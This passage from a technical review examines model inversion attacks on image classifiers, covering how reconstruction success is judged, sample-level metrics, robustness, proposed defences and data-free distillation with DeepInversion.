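### What could be wrong with the new judge

Gemini's performance on real photographs may not carry over to reconstructions, so Ho and colleagues compared its answers with people's. They had four people judge each of 300 reconstructions from ten set-ups, and kept the 215 on which at least three agreed. Gemini answered yes to 95.16% of the faces that people accepted, but also to 22.88% of those they rejected. These percentages are possible only if people accepted 62 of the 215 faces and rejected 153. Gemini therefore accepted 59 of the 62 and 35 of the 153, so people had rejected more than a third of the faces it accepted.

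This suggests that Gemini accepts too many faces, so the true success rates could be even lower than its estimates. If it always accepted 22.88% of the wrong faces and 95.16% of the right ones, its 28.4% acceptance rate for the Plug & Play attack on ResNet-18 would mean that people would accept only about 8% of the faces. But those rates can't hold everywhere, because Gemini accepted just 1.6% of the faces from the generator trained on artworks. It may even accept too few of those, since it could reject a good likeness for looking like a painting.

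In another comparison, with people's judgements as the reference, the false-positive rate was 15.13% for Gemini and 43.70% for the standard test, so Gemini is clearly the better of the two. But the standard test's median rate is much higher, at 78%, when Gemini's answers are the reference. The mix of attacks may explain part of the difference. The comparison with people may also have left out the hardest cases, because it discarded 85 reconstructions, more than a quarter of the sample, on which the four people were evenly split. If many of the faces Gemini rejects are similarly borderline, the standard test's mistakes are less blatant than a false-positive rate of 90% implies.

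Changing the wording of the question or the version of Gemini had little effect on the success rate. Across three wordings, the rate averaged 29.19% with a standard deviation of 3.21 points. It was 28.37% with Gemini 2.0 and 29.08% with Gemini 2.5. The two versions may share the same errors, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right. ChatGPT-5 would be a more independent check. It refused to answer more than three quarters of the original questions, but when the references to identity were removed, it answered yes for 95.19% of matching pairs and 5.57% of non-matching pairs.

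There is strong evidence that attack accuracy overstates how often these attacks produce a recognisable face, but weaker evidence of how much. A yes-or-no question is also a stricter test than the line-up that Fredrikson and colleagues used in 2015. A face could fail the stricter test and still help someone pick the target out of five photographs, which might be all an attacker needs.

### Scoring every training image

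Even a perfect judge of identity would measure only class-level recovery. Li and colleagues propose a measure for sample-level recovery, the Diversity and Distance Composite Score (DDCS). It starts from the training images and is calculated as follows:

1. For each reconstruction, find the nearest training image and record the distance between the two. Li and colleagues use LPIPS, a distance based on a trained network's activations.
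2. Give each training image that has at least one recorded distance the score 1/(d + c). Here d is either the average of its recorded distances or the smallest of them, and c is a constant that keeps the score from becoming huge when d is near zero.
3. Give every other training image a score of 0.
4. Average the scores over all training images.

Suppose there are three training photographs and c is 1. Two reconstructions are nearest to the first photograph, at distances of 0.3 and 0.5, one is nearest to the second at 0.4, and none is nearest to the third. The score is (1/1.4 + 1/1.4 + 0)/3, or 0.48, with average distances and 0.49 with smallest distances. Exact copies of all three photographs would score 1, but copies of just one would score 0.33, however many there were.

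To test the measure, Li and colleagues used real training photographs as the results of an imaginary attack. With only a few photographs per person, attack accuracy was already close to 100%, but DDCS was low. DDCS rose as they added more photographs. They also added duplicates to the complete training set. This worsened the Fréchet Inception Distance, a common measure of how much two collections of images differ, even though the imaginary attack had recovered every training photograph. DDCS stayed high.

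When applied to real attacks, the measure gave much less cause for alarm than attack accuracy did. Li and colleagues trained classifiers on about 51,000 photographs of 1,000 people, and on about 19,000 photographs of dogs labelled by breed. They found that most of the face photographs were not the nearest match to any reconstruction, and that these unmatched photographs usually had more complex features than the matched ones. They also report coverage, but define it differently from Wen and colleagues. They count a training image as covered if some reconstruction lies as close to it as its near neighbours among the training images do. The figures below are for VGG16 networks.

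| Private data | Attack | Attack accuracy | Coverage | DDCS, average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Plug & Play | 97.67% | 32.1% | 0.505 |
| Faces | Li and colleagues | 97.67% | 39.1% | 0.677 |
| Dogs | Plug & Play | 45.70% | 5.7% | 0.178 |
| Dogs | Li and colleagues | 44.23% | 7.8% | 0.279 |

So an attack with an accuracy near 98% failed to cover about two thirds of the face photographs. No attack on any of the four types of network covered more than 40% of the faces or 10% of the dogs.

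Li and colleagues' own attack aims for more variety. They further train a ready-made StyleGAN2, rewarding pictures that the attacked network classifies with confidence. This reward alone filled the pictures with visible artefacts, so they adjust each gradient to keep the generator's output close to natural images. The final set combines reconstructions from the original and retrained generators. For faces, DDCS rose by about a third while the typical distance between matched images stayed about the same, so the attack seems to match more photographs, but no more closely.

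Some of this gain could come from having more reconstructions. The private data contain about 51 photographs per person, so 20 reconstructions can match at most 39% of them, even if all 20 are perfect copies. If each reconstruction were nearest to a random photograph of the right person, 20 would match about 33% of the photographs and 40 would match 55%. Li and colleagues also found that making more reconstructions raises DDCS. An attack that leaves a photograph unmatched might therefore match it with more reconstructions, and comparisons are fair only if every attack produces the same number. Wen and colleagues avoid this problem by making one reconstruction per training image.

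A photograph can be matched without being recovered, because the measure sets no maximum distance and even an image of noise has a nearest photograph. Li and colleagues point out that some reconstructions of dogs share the posture and setting of their nearest training image. But with enough varied pictures of a breed, some will resemble a given photograph by chance.

### One photograph per person, and the missing comparison

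An experiment by Wen and colleagues helps separate the two levels of recovery. They trained six face recognisers on between 1,000 and 20,000 CelebA photographs and attacked them with generator-based methods. For each of 1,000 photographs that were in every training set, they picked the closest reconstruction from each network and asked GPT-4o, another multimodal model, which of the six looked most like the original. For the attack by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4o chose the reconstruction from the network trained on 1,000 photographs 349 times and the one from the network trained on 20,000 photographs 54 times. If training size made no difference, it would have chosen each network's reconstruction about 167 times.

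Wen and colleagues explain that these attacks reconstruct a class, so a close match to one photograph becomes unlikely when the class contains several. The smallest training set apparently had one photograph per person, so an attack that recovers the class can also come close to the sample. Wen and colleagues look for matches only within the intended class, and at this size every static attack that targets a chosen class has 100% coverage, even those with results close to noise.

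Matching reconstructions to photographs at random would cover 64% of the 20,000 photographs, which include about 20 per person. When matched by SSIM, reconstructions from the attack by Zhang and colleagues covered 38%, and those from PLGMI covered 19%. The reconstructions therefore repeatedly resemble the same few photographs, as expected if the search keeps returning to a few prototypes. Li and colleagues also found many near-duplicates, which they attribute to separate searches ending at similar peaks.

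High attack accuracy shows that the search has found features that classifiers trained on the private data associate with a class. It supports a claim of class-level recovery only if people, or a judge that agrees with them, also recognise the person. Even a high DDCS would not be enough to show sample-level recovery. Under the standard Melis and colleagues proposed, the reconstructions would have to match the training photographs better than they match other photographs of the same people. Li and colleagues had 3,000 such other photographs in their test set, about three per person. Comparing the reconstructions with these and with an equal number of training photographs would show whether the attack had recovered anything specific to the training set.

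## Which features of a classifier make its training data visible

If activation maximisation retrieves memorised examples, networks that have memorised more should give better reconstructions. If it retrieves general features of a class, the result should depend on which features the network has learned. Researchers have tested this by training networks in different ways and running the same search on each. Nguyen and colleagues had already found some evidence for general features, since their overfitted ImageNet networks gave worse pictures than one that generalised well.

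### Why robust classifiers have meaningful gradients

Ordinary training minimises a network's average error on the training examples. Adversarial training, which makes a classifier resist adversarial examples, minimises

the average over training examples (x, y) of: the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y)

where L is the error and δ is a change to the image of length at most ε. In practice, a program follows the gradient for a few steps to find a harmful small change to each training image, then trains the network to classify the changed image correctly. The result is called a robust classifier.

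An example adapted from work by Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues shows what this does to the gradient. Suppose images belong to two classes, and each image has a stripe, either bright (+1) or dark (−1), that matches the class in 90% of images. Each of 10,000 other pixels averages 0.03 in one class and −0.03 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. The first class has the higher average in half of these pixels, and the second class in the rest.

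Each pixel alone is a weak predictor of the class. But if a classifier adds the pixels together with the appropriate signs, the total averages +300 for one class and −300 for the other, with a standard deviation of 100. The sign of the total predicts the class correctly 99.9% of the time. An attacker can turn +300 into −300 by changing each pixel by just 0.06, which makes the classifier wrong 99.9% of the time. The same change barely affects the stripe, so the stripe is a robust feature and the pixel pattern is a non-robust one, even though the pattern predicts the class better.

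The best classifier for unaltered images uses both features, and the pixel pattern accounts for 88% of the squared length of its gradient. A search on this classifier therefore mostly adds static. Adversarial training makes the pattern useless, so a robust classifier has to rely on the stripe, which lowers its accuracy to 90% but makes its gradient a picture of the stripe.

*MAGIC* (2022), which generates images with a mildly robust classifier, mentions two explanations from earlier work for why robustness helps. Adversarial training may make a network learn more high-level features, or it may keep the gradients closer to the set of natural images. The two seem compatible, since changing a high-level feature such as a stripe gives another plausible image, while adding a lot of static doesn't. The second also fits Peng and colleagues' finding that the gradients of ordinary face recognisers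 point almost entirely away from the images a generator can produce.

### Generating images with one classifier

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used these gradients to generate pictures without an image generator or a hand-made image prior. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet to resist input changes of length up to 3. To make a picture, they started from a blurry random image and took 60 gradient steps towards the chosen class, staying within a distance of 40 from the start. The pictures look realistic and varied, even though the classifier is only 45% accurate.

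Some of that variety comes from real photographs. Santurkar and colleagues drew the starting images from a normal distribution fitted to the pixels of each class's real images, so they already had typical colours and layouts before optimisation. An attacker without the training data couldn't fit that distribution.

The two standard measures of picture quality give conflicting results. The Inception Score uses another classifier's predictions and is higher when that classifier is confident about each picture and the pictures cover many classes. The robust classifier's pictures scored 259, compared with 233 for BigGAN, a leading generator at the time, and 332 for real photographs. On the Fréchet Inception Distance, where lower is better, they scored 36.0, compared with 7.4 for BigGAN. Santurkar and colleagues attribute the high Inception Score to their pictures being essentially adversarial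 examples, which tend to get confident predictions from other classifiers too. Such pictures can also inflate attack accuracy, because it too relies on another classifier's predictions.

They also covered part of a test photograph and used the search to fill the gap. The results usually resembled the original in content, and some of those that didn't were still plausible pictures. These photographs were not in the training set, so the filled-in content must have come from general features of the class that the classifier had learned.

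Later work used gradients from robust classifiers to steer other generators. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) reports that a diffusion model produces better pictures with guidance from a robust classifier than from an ordinary classifier.

### Inverting a robust network on CIFAR-10

In *Robust or Private?*, Mejia, Gamble and colleagues (2019) asked whether such gradients also expose training data. They attacked a VGG16 and a wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way, and a second wide ResNet trained on it adversarially. Each attack started from a plain grey image and maximised the raw class score.

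The ordinary networks gave sharp lines, checkerboards and repeated fragments, much as Shokri and colleagues had found on the same dataset. The robust network gave clearer pictures, each with a single animal or vehicle standing out from its background. When the target class was "bird", the ordinary ResNet classified the image as a bird within 3 steps, while the robust one took 1,136. In an ordinary network, an adversarial example lies close to almost any starting point, so the search can reach the target class without producing a picture of a bird.

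The scores suggest that the bird was also a good answer for the ordinary network, but not the best one. The ordinary ResNet's average score on training images was 11. Its score was 21 for the bird from the robust network and 150 for the image from its own search, which contained patterns that mean nothing to people.

The robust network's bird was not a training image either. It scored 44, about six times the network's average of 7 on training images. Mejia and colleagues also started the search from a training photograph of a cat, which they note an ideal attack would leave unchanged. With the ordinary ResNet, the search replaced it with several cats. With the robust network, the search kept the cat but exaggerated features common to cats in the dataset, and blurred a foot and trousers in the background. So even with meaningful gradients, the search moves away from a real training example,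 as it did in the plane.

The pictures retained whatever the images in a class had in common. Planes had blue skies, boats had water and trucks had roads, while dogs, whose backgrounds vary more, had only contrasting colours behind them. Lettering on trucks and logos on planes became blurred lines. Santurkar and colleagues saw a similar effect in one of their classifiers, which was trained to tell horses from zebras and apparently associated "horse" with blue sky.

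To measure similarity, Mejia and colleagues used each network's own activations to choose the nearest training image, then measured the pixel distance to it. The average was 82.4 for the robust network, 97.1 for the ordinary ResNet and 132.5 for the VGG16. This is weak evidence that the robust network reveals particular images:

- Each network chose its own nearest images, so the comparison does not use a common standard. The VGG16's activations hardly distinguished one image of a class from another.
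- The robust ResNet trained for twice as many passes through the data as the ordinary one and fitted the training set more closely, with 99.7% accuracy against 95.7%.
- There was no comparison with test images, which might have been just as close.

Mejia and colleagues say more work is needed to tell whether an attack extracts a specific training sample or trends in the dataset. Their pictures are good evidence that an attack can recover class-level information without a generator, on a dataset where the 2015 search had failed.

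### Networks that memorised shuffled labels

Seven years later, Torp, Smith and Breuer tested the role of memorisation more directly in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*. Most of their experiments use the Plug & Play attack on face recognisers trained on FaceScrub.

In one experiment, researchers shuffled the labels of the training photographs, so that a network could learn the training set only by memorising which label each photograph had. A ResNet-152 learned 99.6% of the shuffled labels, but its accuracy on new photographs was 0.1%, no better than guessing.

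Torp and colleagues measured the attack by the distance between each reconstruction and the nearest training photograph in the same class, using the activations of FaceNet, a separate face recognition network. The average distance was 0.77 with the true labels and 1.25 with shuffled labels. A smaller ResNet-18 gave almost the same figures. They conclude that memorisation doesn't drive leakage.

The result does show that this attack is poor at retrieving memorised photographs. The measure is the distance from the reconstruction to the nearest photograph in the class, so a good copy of any one photograph would have produced a small distance, even if the photographs did not all show the same face.

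However, shuffling the labels forces the network to memorise and also makes the classes meaningless. Each class becomes a random mixture of different people, with no shared appearance for a class-level attack to find. Zhang and colleagues' theorem predicts the same failure, because a network that cannot predict the labels of new photographs gives an attacker no information about the distribution of a class. The networks trained on true labels also classified every training photograph correctly, so they may have memorised a good deal too.

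The weights may still contain photographs despite this failure, since the generator may be unable to produce a close match to any of them. Finding out what the memorising networks contain would require a test that works from the weights, like Haim and colleagues'.

### Faces from 3% of the pixels

The second experiment instead removes most of the pixels from the training photographs before training. Torp and colleagues first trained a network with an extra layer that multiplies the pixel at each position by an adjustable weight, and penalised these weights so that most fell to zero. They kept only the list of positions whose weights were not zero, set all other pixels to zero in every training photograph, and trained a new network on the resulting images.

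For the ResNet-152, about 1,100 of the 50,176 positions remained. The table compares this network with an ordinary one, one whose training was stopped early so that its accuracy was similar, and one protected by a defence called TL-DMI.

| Network | Training | Pixels deleted | Test accuracy | Attack accuracy | Face distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | Ordinary | 0% | 95.8% | 88.1% | 0.781 |
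| ResNet-152 | Stopped early | 0% | 91.7% | 63.4% | 0.852 |
| ResNet-152 | TL-DMI | 0% | 91.1% | 16.3% | 1.072 |
| ResNet-152 | Few pixels | 97.8% | 91.0% | 59.2% | 0.819 |
| ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 0% | 95.0% | 90.3% | 0.778 |
| ResNet-18 | Stopped early | 0% | 89.0% | 62.0% | 0.840 |
| ResNet-18 | TL-DMI | 0% | 90.6% | 21.9% | 1.031 |
| ResNet-18 | Few pixels | 97.2% | 89.2% | 54.6% | 0.844 |

Deleting most of the pixels gave little more protection than stopping training early. The stronger IF-GMI attack reached 86.0% accuracy on the ResNet-152 with most pixels deleted and 88.6% with early stopping.

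The network can't contain the exact values of deleted pixels that it never received, so the generator supplies them, as it supplies hair and backgrounds in other attacks. Torp and colleagues give much the same explanation, and say that the attack aims at a likeness of the person, not a pixel-by-pixel copy. They also describe the unseen data as "devastatingly reconstructed", but attack accuracy does not measure how closely the generated pixels match the deleted ones.

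The experiment also removes a smaller share of the information than of the pixels. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, and 1,100 pixels are enough for a picture of about 33 by 33, a size at which a face can still be recognisable. The surviving positions were also the ones most useful for telling people apart. So the network may have depended heavily on the private faces even though it received few of their pixels.

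The result exposes a gap in some theoretical guarantees, which set a lower limit on the variance of any unbiased estimate of the training data. An unbiased estimate is one that is right on average whatever the true values are. No such estimate of the deleted pixels exists, so by this standard they are perfectly protected. But an attacker with a face generator makes guesses that are biased towards typical faces, and the guarantees don't cover biased guesses.

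### What the defences were supposed to remove

Many defences against model inversion aim to reduce how much a network's activations depend on its inputs. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes some of them in these terms, as methods that keep only the features a task requires. Torp and colleagues tested three:

- MID penalises an estimate of the information that the activations contain about the input.
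- BiDO penalises statistical dependence between the input and the activations, and rewards dependence between the activations and the label.
- TL-DMI is the defence, mentioned earlier, that trains only a network's later layers on private photographs. Its developers argued that this reduces the private information in the network, though they didn't claim that this information consisted of memorised photographs.

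The measure of dependence in BiDO is the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). It transforms the input X and the activations Z into long lists of features, φ(X) and ψ(Z), and computes

HSIC(X, Z) = ‖ E[φ(X)ψ(Z)ᵀ] − E[φ(X)] E[ψ(Z)]ᵀ ‖²

where E is an average over the data. If X and Z are independent, the average of the products equals the product of the averages, and HSIC is zero.

On the ResNet-152, HSIC after the first of the network's four main blocks was 71.7 with ordinary training, 73.7 with BiDO and 71.7 with TL-DMI. BiDO slightly increased the quantity it was designed to reduce, and TL-DMI left it unchanged while cutting attack accuracy from 88.2% to 19.0%. Torp and colleagues then changed BiDO's settings until HSIC fell to between 1 and 10 in the first three blocks, but attack accuracy was still 81.5%.

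This is good evidence against the usual explanation of BiDO and TL-DMI, but it doesn't rule out a role for information in general. In the modified version of BiDO, HSIC stayed at 71.8 in the last block, from which the network computes its class scores. MID did lower HSIC there, from 72.7 to 62.0, and reduced attack accuracy to 39.1%. Many HSIC values are also between 72 and 74 regardless of the defence, so the estimate may be too close to a ceiling to show differences.

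### Predicting leakage from robustness

Torp and colleagues propose that the defences work by shifting networks towards non-robust features. In the stripe example, a classifier that used only the pixel pattern would be highly accurate, but a search would return static instead of the stripe. A face recogniser that distinguishes people by imperceptible patterns would similarly give an attacker little information about what anyone looks like.

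If so, the defended networks should be easier to fool. The researchers ran AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and counted the images that a network still classified correctly after all four. At the usual limit, a change of 0.031 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, nearly every network failed on every image. They therefore used much smaller limits. The largest was 0.0025, which is less than one brightness step in an ordinary image file (1/255, or about 0.004).

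The table shows the results for ResNet-152 networks on FaceScrub. It includes two further defences: NegLS, which makes a network overconfident so that the search gets poor gradients, and AT-AT, the researchers' own method.

| Training | Test accuracy | Attack accuracy | Still correct, limit 0.0005 | Still correct, limit 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.8% | 88.2% | 89.9% | 96.0% |
| BiDO | 92.8% | 78.0% | 84.7% | 92.3% |
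| MID | 95.0% | 39.1% | 77.0% | 92.8% |
| TL-DMI | 91.1% | 19.0% | 0.0% | 86.7% |
| NegLS | 90.6% | 16.0% | 76.9% | 90.5% |
| AT-AT | 93.9% | 5.8% | 0.0% | 11.9% |

Torp and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts attack accuracy from test accuracy and from robust accuracy at the three smaller limits. They used 18 networks, trained either ordinarily or with MID, BiDO or TL-DMI. An ordinary linear fit gave an adjusted R² of 0.93, where 1 means perfect prediction. The often-quoted 0.95 is a comparable figure from a beta regression, which keeps the predictions between 0 and 1. Once the formula included robust accuracy, test accuracy added almost nothing.

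The pattern is tentative, partly because eighteen networks are few for a formula with four predictors. The formula also fits less well for the stronger IF-GMI attack, with an R² of 0.63 for the linear version and 0.84 for the beta regression. Test accuracy may add little to the formula because it nearly equals robust accuracy at the smallest limit for most of these networks, as the table shows.

Exceptions also occur at the largest of the three limits. On CelebA, a ResNet-18 with MID was more robust by this measure than the ordinary network, keeping 16.8% of its answers correct compared with 8.4%. It was also less exposed, as attack accuracy fell from 63.4% to 38.6%.

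The relationship does not hold for defences that interfere with the search, and Torp and colleagues did not expect it to. In the table, NegLS protects about as well as TL-DMI, but the classifier keeps most of its robustness. Low attack accuracy can therefore have more than one cause.

### Training a network on imperceptible features

To test whether non-robust features cause the protection, Torp and colleagues developed Anti Adversarial Training (AT-AT), which rewards a network for using them. For each training photograph x of person y, the program:

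1. picks another person y′ at random;
2. finds a tiny change δ that makes the network more likely to classify the photograph as y′;
3. trains the network to classify x as y and x + δ as y′.

The network minimises L(x, y) + λL(x + δ, y′), where λ weights the second term. To a person, x + δ still shows y, so only the imperceptible change δ can justify the label y′. Ordinary adversarial training would train the network to output y for both images.

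Ten ResNet-152 networks were trained on FaceScrub, five randomly assigned to AT-AT and five to ordinary training. Average attack accuracy was 84% with ordinary training and 6.5% with AT-AT, and the average face distance was 0.79 with ordinary training and 1.22 with AT-AT. The network in the table lost about two percentage points of test accuracy.

The AT-AT network lost far more robustness. It classified only 11.9% of the images correctly when each pixel could change by at most 0.00001, about 1/400 of a brightness step. At the usual limit of 0.031, the ordinary network also failed on every image, so AT-AT makes an existing weakness much worse.

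The protection was weaker in other settings. On Stanford Dogs, which contains photographs of 120 breeds, attack accuracy fell only from 82.0% to 38.6%, and test accuracy fell from 86.7% to 81.4%. For a ResNet-18 on CelebA, the IF-GMI attack reached 78.3% with one choice of AT-AT settings and 61.7% with another, compared with 91.3% for the ordinary network.

### Other explanations for the low attack accuracy

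The randomised experiment shows that AT-AT lowers attack accuracy, but not fully why, because AT-AT may change more than the features a network uses. For example, it might make the gradients so erratic that the search fails, even though the network still contains information about what people look like.

In a later paper, Smith and the same two colleagues tested whether better searches get past the defences. They adapted the Plug & Play attack and raised its accuracy for 25 of 26 combinations of ResNet-152 network and dataset. Trap-MID, a leading defence, plants a decoy pattern for the search to find. On FaceScrub, a network protected by Trap-MID leaked more under the new attack than an undefended network did under the old one. Much of the protection reported for such defences had therefore depended on one version of the attack.

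AT-AT was hardly affected, so its protection is less likely to come only from a badly tuned search. Smith and colleagues still call it "not a practical defense" and use it to show how much privacy a network can gain by giving up robustness.

The choice of judge may also explain part of the effect. The usual judge of attack accuracy is a second classifier with ordinary training, which uses non-robust features of its own. When Smith and colleagues replaced it with a robust judge, attack accuracy for the same reconstructions from an adversarially trained recogniser rose from 43.0% to 90.1%. Under the usual judge, adversarial training would have looked like a defence, since attack accuracy for ordinary recognisers was above 80%.

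Ho and colleagues' results raise the same doubt about TL-DMI, which more than halved attack accuracy in their tests but hardly changed the share of faces that Gemini accepted. If TL-DMI mainly makes the attacked network's non-robust features differ from the judge's, robust accuracy could predict attack accuracy without predicting how much of a person's appearance the attack reveals.

For AT-AT, the larger FaceNet distance is some evidence that the likeness really gets worse. But FaceNet may respond to some of the same imperceptible patterns as the usual judge, and its distances also rose for TL-DMI. A better test would be to show the faces from the ten randomised networks to people, or to a judge such as Gemini.

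AT-AT also probably doesn't remove information about appearance in any strict sense. An AT-AT network still identifies 94% of new photographs correctly. Under the assumptions of Zhang and colleagues' theorem, an attacker who knew exactly how natural photographs are distributed could use those predictions to learn what each person looks like. Real attackers have only an approximate generator, and their search can raise the score through patterns that wouldn't occur in a natural photograph. AT-AT seems to rely on this weakness, so a better generator might reduce its protection.

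Overall, the evidence still suggests that the images this search returns come from general features rather than memorised examples. The robust CIFAR-10 network produced pictures of common class features, the networks trained on shuffled labels produced nothing useful, and AT-AT changed the results even though the training photographs stayed the same. Torp and colleagues' title goes further than this evidence supports, because an attack aimed at classes can't show whether reducing information dependency would protect individual photographs.

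### Whether robustness always costs privacy

For individual examples, the relationship between robustness and privacy is less consistent. The usual test is membership inference, an attempt to determine whether a given record was in the training set. *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Shokri and Mittal, 2019) tested six methods for training robust networks and found that all six made membership inference easier.

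A robust network has to fit a whole region around each training image, which can make it more sensitive to that image. This mechanism differs from the one in model inversion. *On the Privacy Effect of Data Enhancement via the Lens of Memorization* (2022) uses it to explain why the risk is higher with larger ε, but also finds that, among adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones aren't necessarily more exposed. Hayes (2020), in *Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning*, proved for a simple kind of data that adversarial training can either raise or lower the risk, depending on ε and the size of the training set.

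Robustness can even protect against inversion if the attacker has no access to the weights. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Privacy*, defended a face classifier that returns only labels. For each query, their method adds random noise to many copies of the image and returns the most common label. The attacker makes small changes to an image and checks whether the label flips, but the noise hides most of those flips. With this defence, the attack's success rate fell from 73% to 4%.

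At a setting that allowed 21% attack success, the classifier kept an accuracy of 98.4%. Differentially private training reached similar protection only by reducing accuracy to 61.7%. Jin and colleagues point out that the two methods protect different things, since differential privacy limits what an attacker can learn from the weights about any one record. Their own method adds noise only to the answers to queries, so an attacker who has the weights can run the classifier without the noise.

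## Making substitute training sets for distillation and unlearning tests

Some researchers use activation maximisation to make images for training another network, or to check whether a network still responds to a class it should have forgotten. In both cases they judge an image by how networks respond to it, so an image can be useful without looking like a training photograph.

### Distillation without the original data

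Distillation trains a small network, the student, to imitate a large one, the teacher. The student is cheaper to run, for instance on a phone. For each image x, the teacher outputs a list of class probabilities p_T(x) and the student outputs its own list p_S(x). Training changes the student's weights to minimise

the sum over all images x of KL(p_T(x), p_S(x))

where KL is the divergence between the two lists. These probabilities carry more information than a label does. If the teacher gives a photograph 70% for "hartebeest" and 25% for "impala", the student also learns that the two animals look alike. The images don't need labels, because the teacher supplies the targets.

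The examples used to train a student network in distillation normally have to come from the original training set or something close to it. That set may be too large to move, or its owner may have released the network but kept the data private. In *Dreaming to Distill*, Yin, Molchanov and colleagues (2019) asked whether they could "somehow recover training data from the already trained model" and use it to train the student.

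### DeepInversion and the statistics stored in a network

Their method, DeepInversion, starts from random noise and minimises

−log P(y | x) + smoothness and length penalties + αR(x)

The first term is activation maximisation for a chosen class y. The last term, R(x), which is weighted by α, is new and relies on batch normalisation.

Many convolutional networks contain batch-normalisation layers. During training, such a layer computes the mean and variance of each channel over a batch of images, where a channel is the output of one feature detector applied across the whole image. It then subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. After training, the network may have to classify a single image, so the layer switches to running averages of the means and variances stored during training. Anyone who receives the network also receives these averages.

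DeepInversion optimises a whole batch of images at once, 256 of them for CIFAR-10. If μ_l and σ_l² are the means and variances that this batch produces in layer l, and m_l and v_l are the stored ones, the new term is

R(x) = Σ_l ( ‖μ_l − m_l‖ + ‖σ_l² − v_l‖ )

Suppose a channel has a stored mean of 2 and variance of 1. A batch of fooling images that drives the channel's average activation to 30 gets a large penalty, even if the teacher assigns every image to the intended class.

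The stored numbers are statistics of the training photographs, so DeepInversion uses more than the class output, and its results can't show what a search over class scores alone would recover. Still, the numbers contain little about any one photograph. A ResNet-50 stores about 53,000 of them, roughly a third of the number of pixel values in one 224 by 224 colour image, and each is an average over many photographs from all classes.

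Yin and colleagues also tried replacing the stored numbers with statistics computed from randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images. With 100 images, a student reached 83.6% accuracy, compared with 84.4% using the stored numbers. The small gap suggests that the term pushes the search towards images that resemble the dataset in general rather than particular photographs.

### How well the students did

On CIFAR-10, the teacher was a ResNet-34 with an accuracy of 95.4%, and the student was a smaller ResNet-18.

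| Terms in the search | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Class term only | 13.6% |
| Plus smoothness and length penalties | 30.0% |
| Plus stored statistics (DeepInversion) | 91.4% |
| Plus a reward for disagreement between teacher and student | 93.3% |

The class term alone produces images that the teacher assigns to the intended class, but a student trained on them did little better than the 10% expected from guessing. The reward in the last row favours images that the teacher can classify but the student can't yet, so the search keeps producing new training images.

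For ImageNet, Yin and colleagues trained a new ResNet-50 to imitate an existing ResNet-50 that had 77.3% accuracy. They compared several sources of training images over 90 passes through the data.

| Source of the images | Number of images | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 215,000 | 76.1% |
| MS COCO photographs | 127,000 | 72.3% |
| DeepInversion | 140,000 | 68.0% |
| BigGAN, a generator trained on ImageNet | 215,000 | 64.0% |

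The often-quoted 73.8% accuracy for DeepInversion comes from a student trained for 250 passes with an extra technique that blends pairs of images. With equal training, students scored lower on DeepInversion's images than on MS COCO, a separate collection of everyday scenes. Students trained on BigGAN's images scored lowest, although those images are realistic and show the right classes. The MS COCO result shows that a student can learn most of what a teacher can do from photographs outside the teacher's training set, so a student's high accuracy is weak evidence that the images it learned from resemble the teacher's training examples.

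Yin and colleagues checked whether their synthetic images copied training photographs in one class, "hand-held computer". They used the teacher's features to find the training photographs closest to the synthetic images, and the two differed visibly. They took this as a sign that the method captures the distribution of the data rather than memorised inputs. They also noticed that backgrounds were mostly simplified, with green for grass and blue for ocean, much like the class-level pictures from the robust CIFAR-10 network. *Post-Pruning Accuracy Recovery via Data-Free Knowledge Distillation* (2025) describes DeepInversion's images as "dream-like" textures, but reports that they were good enough to transfer knowledge to a student.

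### Networks that store no such statistics

Vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and compare the patches with one another, usually have layer normalisation instead of batch normalisation. Layer normalisation computes a mean and variance for each image separately, so it stores no averages for DeepInversion to match.

In *Beyond Statistical Priors*, He, Chu and colleagues (2026) examined what the search loses without these statistics. They matched the statistics of one block of layers at a time and trained a student on the resulting images. Matching only the deepest block worked nearly as well as matching all of them, while matching the early blocks hardly helped. They found the same pattern in a vision transformer when they supplied equivalent statistics themselves. The difficulty with transformers is therefore the missing statistics rather than the architecture itself.

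Recovering a particular photograph requires getting its texture and local appearance right, and early layers respond mainly to these features. If a search can ignore those layers and still produce good training material, then training material can be good without reproducing those details accurately.

Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *Plug-In Inversion*, designed a search that needs neither stored statistics nor penalties. It relies on random changes to the image:

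1. Start with a small patch of noise, an eighth of the final width.
2. Enlarge the patch and surround it with a border of fresh noise.
3. Take 400 gradient steps. At each step, shift the image slightly, make up to 32 copies with randomly altered colours, and improve the average result for the chosen class.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the image reaches full size, which takes seven stages.

Growing the image from the centre stops parts of the object from scattering to the edges. The colour change multiplies each colour channel by a random factor between about 0.37 and 2.72, then shifts it by up to 1 in either direction. A pattern that scores well in only one exact colour no longer helps, so the search has to find shapes that work in many colours. As a result, the finished pictures have strange colours that reveal little about those in the training photographs.

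The same settings worked on dozens of networks. Other networks assigned 77.0% of the images made from a vision transformer to the intended class, compared with 35.2% for a search with smoothness and length penalties. For ResMLP, which uses neither convolutions nor attention, the two searches did about equally well, at 49.2% and 51.3%. Ghiasi and colleagues didn't train students on their images, so it is unclear how well the images would work for distillation.

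### Results from 2025 and 2026

Many recent methods train an image generator from scratch alongside the student, instead of optimising each batch of images separately. *Close Shortcut Wins Long* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this while still matching the stored statistics. With a ResNet-34 as teacher, its ResNet-18 student reached 95.5% on CIFAR-10 and 77.7% on CIFAR-100, slightly above the 95.2% and 77.1% of students trained on the real images. On ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 as both teacher and student, the student reached 69.3%, compared with 75.5% for a ResNet-50 trained on the real images.

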